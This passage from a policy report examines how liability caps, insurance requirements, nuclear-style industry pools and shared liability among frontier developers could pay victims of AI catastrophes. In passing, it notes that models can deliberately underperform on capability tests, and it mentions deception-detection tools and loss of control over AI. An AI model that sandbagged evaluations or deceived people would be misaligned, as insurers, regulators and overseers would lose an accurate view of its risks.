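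The 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima is closer in scale. Japanese law makes nuclear operators strictly liable, with no cap. The plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (Tepco), had to hold 120 billion yen in insurance or other security for it. Compensation has since passed 10 trillion yen, more than 80 times the required security.

Tepco could not pay this from its own funds. The Japanese government created a fund to keep the company solvent and in 2012 took majority control in return for 1 trillion yen. Although the law made Tepco's liability unlimited, victims received compensation largely because the state provided the money.

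It is less clear whether Tepco would have been more careful if it had been richer. In 2008, its engineers calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 meters could reach the plant, but managers ordered more studies instead of building defenses. They may have reasoned that the company could not pay for a disaster, or expected a government rescue. They may also have doubted the calculation, in which case having more money at stake would have made little difference.

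Personal liability had the same problem. In 2022, a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen, far more than any of them could have owned. An appeals court overturned the order in 2025.

### Requiring developers to have more money

A law could require companies to hold a minimum level of assets before they train dangerous models. Shavell objects that this would exclude companies that could pay for the expected harm but not for the full harm if it occurred. In one example, a chemical plant could cause several million dollars of damage, but the expected loss is $100,000. A $2 million asset requirement would exclude an owner who was willing to pay the $100,000 and might have run the plant fairly carefully. Shavell (2005) raises the same concern about insurance requirements in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*.

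The difference would be much larger for AI. If a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, its expected harm would be $100 million, which many start-ups could afford. Almost no company could show that it had $1 trillion, so requiring developers to have enough assets to cover the full potential harm would in effect ban nearly all of them, including those whose models were worth the risk.

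Shavell also considers direct safety regulation and criminal penalties. A company with little or no money still has to follow safety rules, and its managers can still go to prison. But regulators need to know which precautions to require, and a company that follows the rules doesn't pay for the harm it still causes, so it may do too much of the risky activity.

### Is a lack of money the main problem?

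Trout originally agreed with Weil but changed position in the 2025 paper, concluding that the leading developers have so much money that another $20 billion of coverage would make little difference to most of them. Trout wrote that this conclusion "came as a surprise." Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents.

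This is an intuition about two executives, and it concerns amounts far below the cost of a pandemic. Trout's stronger objection is that the judgment-proof model assumes a company cares only about its present assets, when a bankrupt developer also loses its future profits. Anthropic's shareholders could lose $1.5 trillion, several times the company's cash, so they have more reason to prevent a $500 billion disaster than its cash alone would suggest. The victims of such a disaster still might not get $500 billion.

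Trout now considers other problems at least as important, most prominently the race between developers. Competition encourages them to fix faults that annoy customers, such as made-up answers, but preventing a rare catastrophe doesn't attract many customers. As evidence of neglect, Trout cites reports that companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release. In a survey of machine learning experts, 70% said safety research should have a higher priority.

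Developers also share a reputation. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies realized that one careless operator could ruin the whole industry and set up an organization to inspect each other's plants. A developer that skimps on safety keeps all the savings but bears only part of the damage to the industry's reputation. Trout also points to spillovers from safety research and to overconfidence, which is especially likely among start-up founders because investors reward people who take large risks.

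These problems can make limited assets matter more. Suppose a start-up worth $50 billion has a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $16 trillion disaster. Three months of extra testing would halve that chance, but would also raise the chance that competitors drive the company out of business by ten percentage points. The delay would cost the owners $5 billion on average, but would reduce their expected loss from a disaster by at most $25 million, because they cannot lose more than the $50 billion the company is worth. If they had to bear the full $16 trillion, the testing would save them $8 billion on average, so they would wait.

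A larger amount at stake might not correct overconfidence, though. If the founders believed the chance of disaster was 1 in 100,000, they would release the model immediately even if they had to bear the whole loss.

Weil gives more weight to the limits on what a company can pay. In Weil's view, most of the expected harm from AI probably comes from disasters so large that courts could not make anyone pay for them. Even if developers paid in full for every smaller accident, they would still take too many risks. An example with invented probabilities shows why. It assumes that the developer can lose $200 billion:

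| Loss | Chance per year | Expected harm | Developer's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1 in 100 | $100 million | $100 million |
| $200 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $200 million | $200 million |
| $16 trillion | 1 in 10,000 | $1.6 billion | $20 million |
| Total | | $1.9 billion | $320 million |

The developer would pay in full for 99% of these accidents but bear only 17% of the expected harm. If it could lose $1.5 trillion, it would still bear only 24%. But if the chance of the largest disaster were 1 in 1 million, a developer with $200 billion to lose would bear 95% of the expected harm.

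Trout and Weil are therefore partly answering different questions. Trout tested whether the leading companies could pay an amount that insurers could cover, and most of them can. Weil is concerned with losses that neither developers nor insurers could cover. How much a developer's limited assets matter depends largely on the likelihood of those extreme losses, which is one of the hardest things to estimate about an AI model.

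## Whether insurers could cover a higher cap

Lawmakers could require developers to carry insurance for part or all of a high liability cap, so that insurers can pay victims when a developer cannot. This works only if insurers will sell that much coverage, and so far they have sold very little for AI catastrophes.

Much of the published analysis comes from Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a firm that insures AI and could benefit from laws requiring such insurance. Trout wrote the 2024 paper as an independent researcher, and the company did not fund the 2025 one.

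### What makes a risk insurable

An insurer takes a premium from each of many customers and pays the few who suffer losses. Leung and colleagues assess AI with a shortened list of tests from Baruch Berliner's 1982 work on insurability. Under these tests, losses should happen by chance, and insurers should be able to estimate their likelihood and size. There should be a maximum possible loss, and one customer's loss should not make another's more likely. The premium has to be low enough for the customer and high enough for the insurer.

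Insurers cover losses that happen by chance from the policyholder's point of view, and most AI catastrophes would qualify. Fire insurers won't pay owners who burn down their own houses, but no developer wants its model to black out a country. Even a terrorist's deliberate attack would qualify, because the developer didn't intend it. Moral hazard is a harder problem, because developers have less incentive to take care when someone else bears part of the loss.

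Insurers would struggle to estimate the losses. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Such records could help an insurer price copyright claims, but they are little help in estimating the chance of a three-month blackout. For rare disasters such as hurricanes and terrorist attacks, insurers model how the damage would happen. Trout's review of their record on cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism found that they priced dangers fairly well once they had thought of them. Insurers were unprepared for the September 11 attacks and the long COVID-19 lockdowns. People have discussed AI catastrophes for years, but the first one could still take a form that nobody has modeled.

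The harm from AI has no natural maximum short of extinction, but an insurer can cap what it pays by writing a policy limit into the contract.

A bigger obstacle is that many businesses could claim at once. Suppose an insurer sells $10 million policies to 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of claiming the full amount. On average, the insurer pays $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will pay more than $200 million in fewer than one year in 500. But if all the businesses use the same AI model, and claim only when a fault in that model affects them all, the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other.

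Leung and colleagues cite Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who said that insurers may be able to absorb a very large loss at one company but cannot easily price a model provider's mistake that causes "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk." Even Trout and colleagues, who want insurers to cover much more AI risk, advise them to exclude losses from failures at model providers for now. Insuring the developers themselves is also difficult because there are only a handful of frontier developers, so an insurer can't average its losses over thousands of similar customers.

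Premiums would reflect all this uncertainty. Trout gives typical prices as a percentage of the policy limit, which imply the following costs for $300 million of coverage:

| Type of insurance | Yearly premium, as a share of the limit | Cost of $300 million in coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 0.05% to 0.5% | $150,000 to $1.5 million |
| Technology errors | 0.3% to 3% | $0.9 million to $9 million |
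| AI catastrophe (estimate) | 6% to 10% | $18 million to $30 million |

A large developer could afford the $30 million premium but might not think the insurance was worth it. A 10% annual premium equals the expected payout only if the developer uses up its policy once every ten years on average. A developer that believes the chance of doing so is 1 in 1,000 a year would be paying 100 times what it expects to get back.

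### How much coverage insurers could provide

Trout draws on other industries to estimate that a company can get at most about $20 billion in coverage. The largest single policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators, appear to be in the low billions of dollars, and some companies combine several.

Insurers have much more money than that in total. American property and casualty insurers, which cover most risks other than life and health, have a combined surplus (assets minus liabilities) of about $1.1 trillion. But the same surplus backs their policies on houses, cars and factories. Trout estimates that their policy limits add up to $30 trillion to $45 trillion. A single $200 billion AI claim would use up 18% of the surplus, and a major hurricane could hit the same month. Regulators also discourage insurers from taking such large risks. European rules, for example, require insurers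 to hold enough capital to survive a year's reasonably foreseeable losses with 99.5% confidence.

The practical limit on coverage for AI catastrophes is much lower than $20 billion. After talking to insurers, Trout concluded that a few might offer a few hundred million dollars at high prices, but that the market would probably fail for coverage much above $500 million.

If a developer's liability were capped at 10% of the harm its model could cause, $20 billion in insurance would cover the full cap for a model that could cause $200 billion in damage. Insurance of $500 million would cover the full cap only for models that could cause up to $5 billion in damage, which is about the size of the AI hacking theft that Stix and colleagues priced.

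Trout and colleagues think large businesses could buy billions of dollars of AI coverage by 2030 if insurers share data on incidents, build models of AI catastrophes and agree on safety standards. They don't expect ordinary insurance to cover the worst risks, including AI-assisted biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems. For these, they suggest government support, a mutual (an insurer that its customers own) or catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens.

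### The market in 2025 and 2026

Many ordinary business policies don't mention AI but might still cover losses it causes, which insurers call silent coverage. A general liability policy might pay if an AI-controlled machine injured someone, and a technology policy might pay if a badly built AI system wrote faulty code. According to Trout, brokers in 2025 generally expected existing policies to cover most AI losses so far, partly because courts tend to interpret ambiguous contracts in the customer's favor.

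Insurers have begun to remove coverage for AI. Verisk, which writes standard forms for the insurance industry, has introduced exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, and some insurers have adopted broader ones. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are spreading and that most clients of insurance brokers haven't checked their policies. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a divided market with no clear standard.

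A small market for AI insurance has developed. Of the 26 items that Leung and colleagues compared, 14 were AI policies or add-ons and six were exclusions. The comparison relies on insurers' public descriptions, so the actual contracts may cover less. The German insurer Munich Re has offered coverage since 2018 for models whose performance declines over time. Newer products cover made-up answers, copyright claims or deepfake fraud. These are mostly everyday failures rather than catastrophes.

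The leading developers appear to have little coverage for their size. Semafor, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI got coverage for emerging AI risks through Aon. Sources disagreed about the amount, and the highest figure was $300 million, 1.5% of Trout's $20 billion. According to EconoFact, OpenAI could not buy as much insurance as it might need for lawsuits, and some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead.

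Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The company has also promised to cover some other parties' losses without limit. In its IPO filing, Anthropic warns that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). This warning is better evidence about insurance than about the likelihood of a catastrophe. Anthropic knows what insurers have offered it, but companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in such filings.

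*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) calls for government measures to reverse that retreat and build a strong AI insurance market.

### Trout's proposal for capped liability

In the 2024 paper, Trout proposed special rules for "Critical AI Occurrences," events that cause or easily could have caused a catastrophic loss. A law might define them by the amount of damage, the type of failure or the kind of threat, such as a biological weapon.

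Developers would be strictly liable for these events, and their liability would be exclusive, so victims could not sue the developers' customers or suppliers. Trout argues that developers can usually prevent such disasters at the lowest cost. Exclusive liability would also concentrate the available insurance. If insurers would risk $500 million on a disaster and victims could sue five companies, each company might get only $100 million in coverage. If victims could sue only the developer, its policy could cover the full $500 million.

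Trout proposes requiring developers to buy insurance and capping their liability well above what they could pay themselves. Trout reasons that such a cap would barely reduce victims' compensation, because bankruptcy would limit it anyway, while the insurance would add to what they could collect. Compulsory insurance would also cover overconfident developers, who might otherwise buy none, and would turn an uncertain future loss into a certain annual bill.

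The proposal follows the American nuclear industry, and the government would deal with losses that private insurers could not cover.

Trout's example of a high cap is $200 billion, ten times the later estimate of the most coverage a company can buy. Trout's reasoning requires a cap well above what any developer could pay, but Anthropic could now draw on about $226 billion. By that reasoning, the cap would have to be higher, which would put it even further above the available coverage.

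### Do insurers need a legal cap?

Trout argues that a cap helps make the risk insurable and that premiums would be prohibitive without one. But the policy limit already caps what an insurer pays:

insurer's payment = min(harm, legal cap, policy limit)

Suppose a developer has a $2 billion policy and causes $50 billion in damage:

| Legal cap | Developer owes | Insurer pays | Developer pays the rest |
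|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 billion | $2 billion | $48 billion |
| $20 billion | $20 billion | $2 billion | $18 billion |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 |

A cap on liability reduces what the insurer pays only if the cap is below the policy limit, but Trout wants a cap far above that limit. Insurers also cover policyholders whose liability is unlimited, including most drivers and Japan's nuclear operators.

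Lawmakers can set the amount of insurance developers must carry separately from the amount they are liable for, as Weil proposes. Trout's argument would be stronger if the law required developers to insure their entire liability, because insurers are very unlikely to offer unlimited coverage for AI catastrophes.

A cap could still help insurers in smaller ways. In many American states, an insurer that unreasonably refuses to settle a claim within the policy limit can end up owing the full judgment, and a cap would limit that risk. A cap could also reduce the legal costs that insurers often pay for their customers, since those costs tend to rise with the amount at stake.

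However, a cap could make insured developers less careful. A developer with a $2 billion policy and unlimited liability would lose its own money in any larger disaster. If the cap were also $2 billion, the developer would lose little beyond its deductible and reputation. In the 2025 paper, Trout accepts that a cap might increase moral hazard, but expects the effect to be small if the cap is high. A high cap would mainly protect developers and their investors, who would otherwise bear the losses above the policy limit.

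### Could strict liability leave victims worse off?

More insurance does not always benefit the people it is supposed to protect. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) considers strict liability for companies that sell AI, which many scholars favor because AI systems' decisions are so hard to explain that victims would rarely be able to prove negligence. Geistfeld objects that many victims already have health insurance or similar coverage. If sellers insure against the same injuries, customers pay twice, once through their own premiums and again through higher prices.

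The next table uses invented numbers. In it, health insurers add 20% to the expected cost of injuries to cover their own expenses, liability insurers add 50% because they also have to pay for lawyers, and strict liability prevents 10% of injuries by making sellers more careful.

| Yearly amount per customer | Without strict liability | With strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of injuries | $100 | $90 |
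| Health insurance premium | $120 | $108 |
| Increase in the product's price | $0 | $135 |
| Average damages received | $0 | $90 |
| Net cost to the customer | $120 | $153 |

The customer is $33 worse off even though the product is safer. Strict liability would have to prevent about 30% of injuries for the customer to break even. The example assumes the customer keeps both payments. If health insurers could reclaim their money from the damages, their premiums should fall and strict liability would look better.

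Geistfeld's argument is most convincing for ordinary injuries to customers. The victims of an AI-assisted attack on the electricity grid might never have bought anything from the developer, so they wouldn't have paid for its insurance. Trout also finds that the economy is largely uninsured against AI catastrophes, which leaves less coverage to duplicate. But some duplication could remain, because an engineered pandemic would lead to claims on life and health insurance as well as on the developer's policy. The same reinsurers, which insure insurers, might have to help pay for all of them.

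### Would insurers make developers safer?

Insurance means a developer loses less from an accident, so it can make accidents more likely unless the insurer does enough to prevent them. Insurers can inspect their customers, charge careful ones less, or refuse to cover those that don't take certain precautions. They can also pay for safety research. In 1894, American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to manage the new dangers of electricity. Car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did, and later lobbied to make airbags compulsory.

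Trout's review of research on pollution insurance found mixed results. Coverage for small, frequent pollution sometimes made companies less careful, while coverage for large accidents, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, seemed to make them more careful. Trout expects insurers to make more effort when a single claim could hurt them badly. Industry insiders said policies above about $100 million get much more attention than smaller ones.

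Trout therefore thinks the details of an insurance requirement matter a great deal:

| | Version Trout expects to achieve little | Version Trout prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy insurance | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| Risks covered | Many kinds of harm, often excluding catastrophes | Specific catastrophes, with no exclusions for common causes |
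| Policy limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Who can provide it | Almost any insurer, including the developer's own subsidiary | Highly rated insurers that the developer does not own alone |

The last row matters because many large companies own a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A developer could use a captive to satisfy the law without any outsider examining the developer's safety practices.

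The preferred version requires four times as much coverage as Trout thinks the market would readily supply. Trout proposes that governments encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurers form a joint pool if the developers don't. The American nuclear industry has both kinds of insurer. The pool, American Nuclear Insurers, employs nuclear engineers to inspect power plants and uses their findings to set premiums.

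Trout prefers a single insurer because competition can discourage safety work. An insurer that spends money making a developer safer may lose that developer to a rival with lower prices. But under negligence, courts often judge a company's care by comparing it with the rest of its industry, so a single insurer could reduce its payouts by keeping the industry's standards low. Strict liability would remove that incentive, which is one reason Trout favors it.

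### Lessons from cyber insurance

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw more pessimistic lessons from cybersecurity in a 2025 paper on the limits of regulating AI safety through liability and insurance. As Trout recounts, they found that insurers had trouble judging how secure a particular company was, and instead based premiums heavily on things that are easy to check, such as the company's size and industry. Insurers also hired lawyers who kept damaging information hidden, which helped companies avoid liability but could increase harm.

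AI insurers might do no better, because the technology changes quickly and models can deliberately underperform on capability tests. Trout acknowledges this but replies that insurers have tools besides pricing. Cyber insurers often make customers use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. AI insurers could similarly require defenses against malicious instructions hidden in text that a model reads.

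Trout also argues that even crude premiums would help. A developer whose premium rose with the scale of its operations would have a reason to release fewer risky models or to release them more slowly. It would still have no reason to take precautions that the insurer couldn't observe. Trout adds that government regulators would face the same difficulty, since most experts work for AI companies. This is a fair defense of insurers compared with regulators, but it doesn't show that either would do the job well.

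The insurer also has no financial interest in preventing losses above the policy limit. In the earlier example, a $50 million precaution halves a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. With a $2 billion policy, the precaution saves the insurer only $1 million on average, so the insurer would not pay for it. A joint pool could still demand it, because the developer would bear the cost and could not operate without insurance. A mutual might be more reluctant, since its owners would be the developers that had to spend the $50 million. They might agree anyway if they feared that one company's disaster would turn the public against them all, as American nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island.

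## Who pays for losses above the cap

By default, victims bear any losses above the liability cap, but a law can shift some of those losses to other companies in the industry or to taxpayers. The American nuclear industry has operated under such a law since 1957.

### The layers of the Price-Anderson Act

The Price-Anderson Act compensates victims from layers of funding, each used only after the one before it runs out. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the rules for reactors that can generate at least 100 megawatts of electricity, which include every commercial reactor now operating in the United States.

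A nuclear site's own insurance pays first. Every site must carry $500 million in liability coverage, the most that insurers will sell. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million a year, or 0.22% of the policy limit. Trout's estimate for AI catastrophe insurance was 6% to 10%.

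The rest of the industry pays next. If an accident causes more than $500 million in damage, the operator of every covered reactor in the country owes up to $158 million, plus a 5% surcharge if the money still falls short. These payments are known as retrospective premiums, because operators pay them only after an accident. With 95 reactors in the pool, the total is:

$500 million + (95 × $165.9 million) = $16.3 billion

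This is also the industry's liability cap. An accident at one reactor that caused $100 billion in damage would divide as follows:

| Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|
| The site's insurer | $0.5 billion |
| All 95 reactors | $15.8 billion |
| Victims, unless Congress acts | $83.7 billion |

The operator that caused the accident would pay the same $165.9 million per reactor as every other operator, or 0.17% of the damage. It would also lose its reactor and have to clean up the site, so it would still have strong reasons to avoid an accident. An AI developer has less of its own property at risk, because its data centers might be undamaged if attackers used its model to black out a country.

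Victims depend on Congress to cover losses above the cap. According to a 2021 NRC report, Congress committed itself in 1975 to protecting the public after a nuclear accident with losses above the cap. In 1988 it adopted the goal of "full and prompt compensation" and a procedure for drawing up compensation plans. But the act doesn't specify a source of funding, and a future Congress could pay only part of the loss. Most victims would have no insurance of their own, because American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

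The government's role was originally larger. In 1957, insurers would cover only $60 million, so the government promised another $500 million, which made the cap $560 million. In 1975, Congress began replacing the public money with payments from the industry. It finished in November 1982, when the 80th large reactor received its license. Small reactors still have the older arrangement, in which the government pays whatever their insurance doesn't cover, up to a total of $560 million.

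Congress has renewed the act repeatedly, most recently in 2024, when it added 40 years to the authority to cover new reactors, which now runs to the end of 2065.

### How quickly victims would get the money

The pool would take almost seven years to pay the full $16.3 billion. To protect operators' finances, the law limits retrospective premiums to $24.7 million per reactor each year, so the pool can supply only about $2.3 billion a year.

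In a 2011 report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, published by Earth Track, Koplow estimated that a similar delay reduced the value of the pool from $12.7 billion to $8.5 billion. That estimate discounts later payments at a high rate, 12% a year. At 3%, today's $16.3 billion pool would be worth about $14.6 billion. Koplow also warns that some operators might default during those years, because a major accident would hurt the whole industry's finances.

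The insurance layer paid quickly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Coverage was available by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. Adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families and asked them to return what they didn't use, and some did. Insurers also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, insurers had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million in private coverage available at the time of the accident.

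No American accident has exceeded the first layer, so the industry pool and the promise from Congress, which would matter most in a catastrophe, have never been tested.

### What the nuclear cap is worth

A cap saves operators the cost of insuring losses above it. This saving is an implicit subsidy:

subsidy = premium for full coverage − premium for coverage up to the cap

Some defenders of the act have argued that there is no subsidy, because the government has never had to pay for an accident above the limit. Anthony Heyes, an economist at the University of London, rejects this argument in the magazine Regulation (2002). He points out that a government offer to pay for someone's car insurance would be valuable whether or not the person crashed.

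The size of the subsidy is much harder to estimate. Dubin and Rothwell made the first formal estimate in 1990. They assumed that the premiums reactor operators already paid reflected insurers' knowledge of the risk, then extrapolated from those premiums to what insurers would charge for full coverage. Their estimates ranged up to $33 million per reactor per year in 2001 dollars. In 1998, Heyes and Liston-Heyes corrected an error in how the earlier paper interpreted the insurance rules, which reduced the estimate by a factor of about ten.

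The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* used a different method in 2008. It took the probability of accidents from a study of a plant in Virginia and the damage from a study of a plant near Philadelphia, and counted each death as $5 million in liability. The result was about $600,000 per reactor per year.

| Estimate | Subsidy per reactor per year | For 95 reactors |
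|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | $0.6 million | $57 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | Up to about $3 million | About $300 million |
| Dubin and Rothwell | Up to $33 million | $3.1 billion |

The highest figure is 55 times the lowest, though the figures are in dollars from different years. Grist also reports a federal Energy Information Administration estimate of about $30 million per reactor. That estimate may not be independent of the others, since Heyes knew of only two formal attempts to measure the subsidy.

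Heyes considers both attempts unreliable, including the one Heyes co-wrote. Both assume that someone at an insurance company knows the true risk of a meltdown and has priced it correctly, but Heyes writes that "no such person exists." The Congressional Budget Office also cautions against treating its own result as precise.

Even the higher estimates may be small compared with the cost of a nuclear plant. The Congressional Budget Office calculated that an extra $6 million a year in premiums would raise the cost of electricity from a new plant by about 1%, so $33 million would raise it by 5% to 6%. Yet the industry regards the cap as a condition for building new reactors. It may think the risk is larger than these estimates imply, or investors may care more about a small chance of losing everything than about the average cost.

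A cap for AI developers would create the same kind of subsidy as the nuclear cap, and economists would have even less evidence for estimating its size. Insurers have sold nuclear coverage for more than 60 years, and engineers have modeled meltdowns at particular plants, but nobody has comparable evidence about AI catastrophes.

Heyes also argues that because the cap weakens operators' incentives, the public has to rely more on safety regulators. Regulators may not be able to make up for the weaker incentives. In a Canadian court case about a similar cap, the economist Ralph Winter testified that an internal memo from the utility Ontario Hydro showed that the company still had discretion over safety under regulation and looked for alternatives to spending more on safety.

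### Unlimited liability in Japan

Japan puts no cap on a nuclear operator's liability, but most of the compensation after the Fukushima accident came through the state, because Tepco could not pay.

The Congressional Research Service estimates that the Fukushima nuclear accident did more than $90 billion in damage to the public, and compares that with what American law would provide. Because three reactors released radiation, a similar American accident would count as three incidents, with a combined cap of $47.8 billion. Operators would owe about $498 million for every reactor in the country. Congress would then have to decide what to do about the remaining $42 billion.

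The American system would therefore raise more from the industry under rules set in advance. Japan's system gave the government more leverage over the company responsible, because Tepco's debt allowed the state to take majority control. An American operator would owe nothing above the cap, so Congress would have no debt to exchange for shares, although it could tax the industry.

### Friedman's plan to make AI developers cover one another

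Operators in the nuclear pool pay for accidents at plants they don't own. Friedman proposes a similar system for AI, called shared residual liability, in which frontier developers would jointly cover catastrophic damages that one of them could not pay. It is based on state guaranty associations, which charge solvent insurance companies to pay the customers of failed ones.

Suppose Firm D causes a $130 billion disaster and can pay only $30 billion, leaving a shortfall of $100 billion. Three other developers divide it according to how risky a regulator judges each of them to be:

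| Firm | Risk score | Share of the $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | $50 billion |
| B | 30 | $30 billion |
| C | 20 | $20 billion |

Without the plan, victims would recover 23% of their losses. With it, they would recover everything, provided the three firms could pay.

The nuclear pool charges every large reactor the same amount, however safe it is. In Friedman's plan, a developer can lower its share by becoming safer, though the effect is modest in this example. If Firm A reduced its score from 50 to 40, its share would fall from $50 billion to 40/90 of the shortfall, or $44.4 billion. If the chance of D's disaster were 1 in 1,000 a year, this would save A an average of $5.6 million a year.

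The plan gives A a stronger reason to care about D's safety. Suppose $40 million a year in extra testing at D would halve the chance of the disaster. D would not pay for the tests, because it can lose no more than $30 billion and so would save only $15 million a year on average. A would save $25 million, B $15 million and C $10 million. None of these three rivals would save enough to pay for the tests alone, but together they would save $50 million, so they could profitably fund the tests or press D to run them.

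Developers would also be more willing to share safety research, since a safer competitor would be less likely to cause losses they had to pay for.

Friedman's plan applies only after a court has found a developer liable, and it works under either negligence or strict liability. Friedman acknowledges that it would have little effect if courts rarely held developers liable.

### When the other firms would start paying

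Friedman's simplest answer to moral hazard is to make the other firms pay only after the responsible firm has paid all it can. In the example, D loses its entire $30 billion with or without the plan, so the plan doesn't weaken its reason to be careful.

A lower trigger would weaken D's incentive to prevent the disaster. If the others started paying once damages passed $10 billion, halving the chance of the disaster would save D $5 million a year instead of $15 million.

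Even so, Friedman thinks bankruptcy might sometimes be the wrong trigger. The failing company could be close to an important advance in safety, or a less careful rival could buy its technology and hire its staff. Lawmakers could instead set the trigger at a fixed amount or at a percentage of what the company could pay, or let an official decide. The last option would be risky because a large developer might expect the government to consider it too important to fail.

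To limit moral hazard under a lower trigger, Friedman suggests treating the other firms' payments as loans that the responsible company must repay. The government could also restrict that company's access to grants and legal safe harbors. The loans would help only if the company survived and earned enough to repay them.

Friedman adds that moral hazard already exists, because a company that cannot pay for a disaster leaves the cost to the public. Shared liability would move that cost to other developers, who are better able than the public to reduce the risk. This argument is persuasive if developers can see what their rivals are doing. They know far more about AI than most regulators, but they keep many details of their models secret from each other.

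### Would safety agreements violate antitrust law?

Developers might agree on minimum safety practices and outside audits to reduce their shared risk. Antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors because companies can use them to raise prices or keep out new rivals. Friedman expects genuine safety agreements to survive the "rule of reason," under which a court weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. To remove doubt, Congress could include an explicit antitrust exemption in the law.

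The exemption would need limits. An agreement to share a tool for detecting deception in models would probably do little harm to competition. An agreement to delay new models by six months might prevent a disaster, but it would let the companies keep selling their old ones without competition. Large developers could also demand audits that start-ups could not afford. The law could require a regulator to approve each agreement, but this would bring back some of the delay Friedman wants to avoid.

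### Do safe firms subsidize reckless ones?

The most obvious objection to shared liability is that it makes careful companies pay for others' mistakes. In the example, Firm C has the lowest risk score but owes $20 billion for a disaster it did nothing to cause.

Basing shares on risk reduces this unfairness but doesn't remove it, because the formula only divides the bill among the firms that are left. It doesn't charge D beforehand, so D pays nothing for the risk it creates for the others, which costs them an average of $100 million a year.

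The subsidy depends on wealth as well as safety. If Firm A could pay $300 billion, it could cover its own $130 billion disaster without help, but it would still have to contribute when a poorer company caused one. A wealthy developer could therefore pay for a start-up's accident without getting similar protection in return, even if both were equally careful.

One solution would be to charge developers in advance, as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation charges banks. D would pay $100 million a year into a fund, much like the tax that Viscusi and Zeckhauser proposed for oil drillers. This would be fairer and would encourage D to take more care, but the charge would be as hard to set as that tax.

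The objection is weaker as a defense of the current rules, because those rules would leave the $100 billion to victims who had no part in developing AI. Firms A, B and C at least profit from the industry and can influence its practices.

### Could one disaster bankrupt the industry?

Shared liability could spread one company's failure to the others. Suppose the three firms have the following resources:

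| Firm | Amount it could pay | Share of the shortfall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $300 billion | $50 billion | Survives |
| B | $150 billion | $30 billion | Survives |
| C | $15 billion | $20 billion | Fails, leaving $5 billion unpaid |

If the safest company goes bankrupt, the law has to specify who covers the $5 billion it can't pay. Dividing that amount between A and B according to their risk scores would mean A owes another $3.1 billion and B another $1.9 billion.

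A larger disaster would ruin all four firms. Including D's $30 billion, they could pay $495 billion, about 3% of the $16 trillion that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States. They may be able to pay even less, because customers and investors might abandon every developer at once.

The nuclear pool avoids a chain of bankruptcies by limiting what each reactor owes in total and per year. An AI law could set the same kinds of limits. If A, B and C paid over ten years, they would owe $5 billion, $3 billion and $2 billion a year, and C might manage its share if its business survived. A limit on the total would protect the companies further, but it would also be a new liability cap, and losses above it would go unpaid.

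The pool would also have far fewer members than the nuclear one. Nuclear operators can raise $15.8 billion from 95 reactors, but raising the same amount from four AI developers would require almost $4 billion from each. If one of them failed, the pool would lose a quarter of its funding.

Lawmakers would also have to decide which companies belong to the pool, which Friedman treats as a separate design question in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, a shorter account of the plan. If a foreign company or a small developer outside the pool caused the disaster, victims might have no claim on the pool. If the pool covered outsiders, its members would be paying for harm caused by companies they had little power to monitor.

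### Proposals for a government backstop

Trout's 2024 proposal and the later report by Trout and colleagues both suggest that governments cover part of the loss from an AI catastrophe. The 2024 proposal would also charge developers fees for the risk of extinction.

Trout and colleagues worry partly about what happens after a first disaster. Insurers stopped covering terrorism after the September 11 attacks, and they say this loss of coverage froze construction and grounded aircraft. If insurers withdrew from AI after a catastrophe, businesses that depend on it might have to stop operating. A backstop agreed in advance could keep insurance available. They recommend that the American government also model AI catastrophes within its existing terrorism insurance program.

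Nuclear law already contains three versions of a backstop:

| Government's promise | Where it applies | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|
| To pay a fixed amount above private insurance | Reactors under 100 megawatts | The operator's insurer |
| To pay the contractor's entire liability, up to $16.6 billion | Department of Energy nuclear sites | The government |
| To decide after the disaster | Large commercial reactors | The whole industry |

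In the second version, the backstop can remove a company's financial responsibility for accidents. Contractors at the Department of Energy's nuclear sites don't pay for accidents, so the government uses penalties to encourage care. It can fine the contractors for safety violations, and employees who knowingly and willfully break the rules can face criminal penalties.

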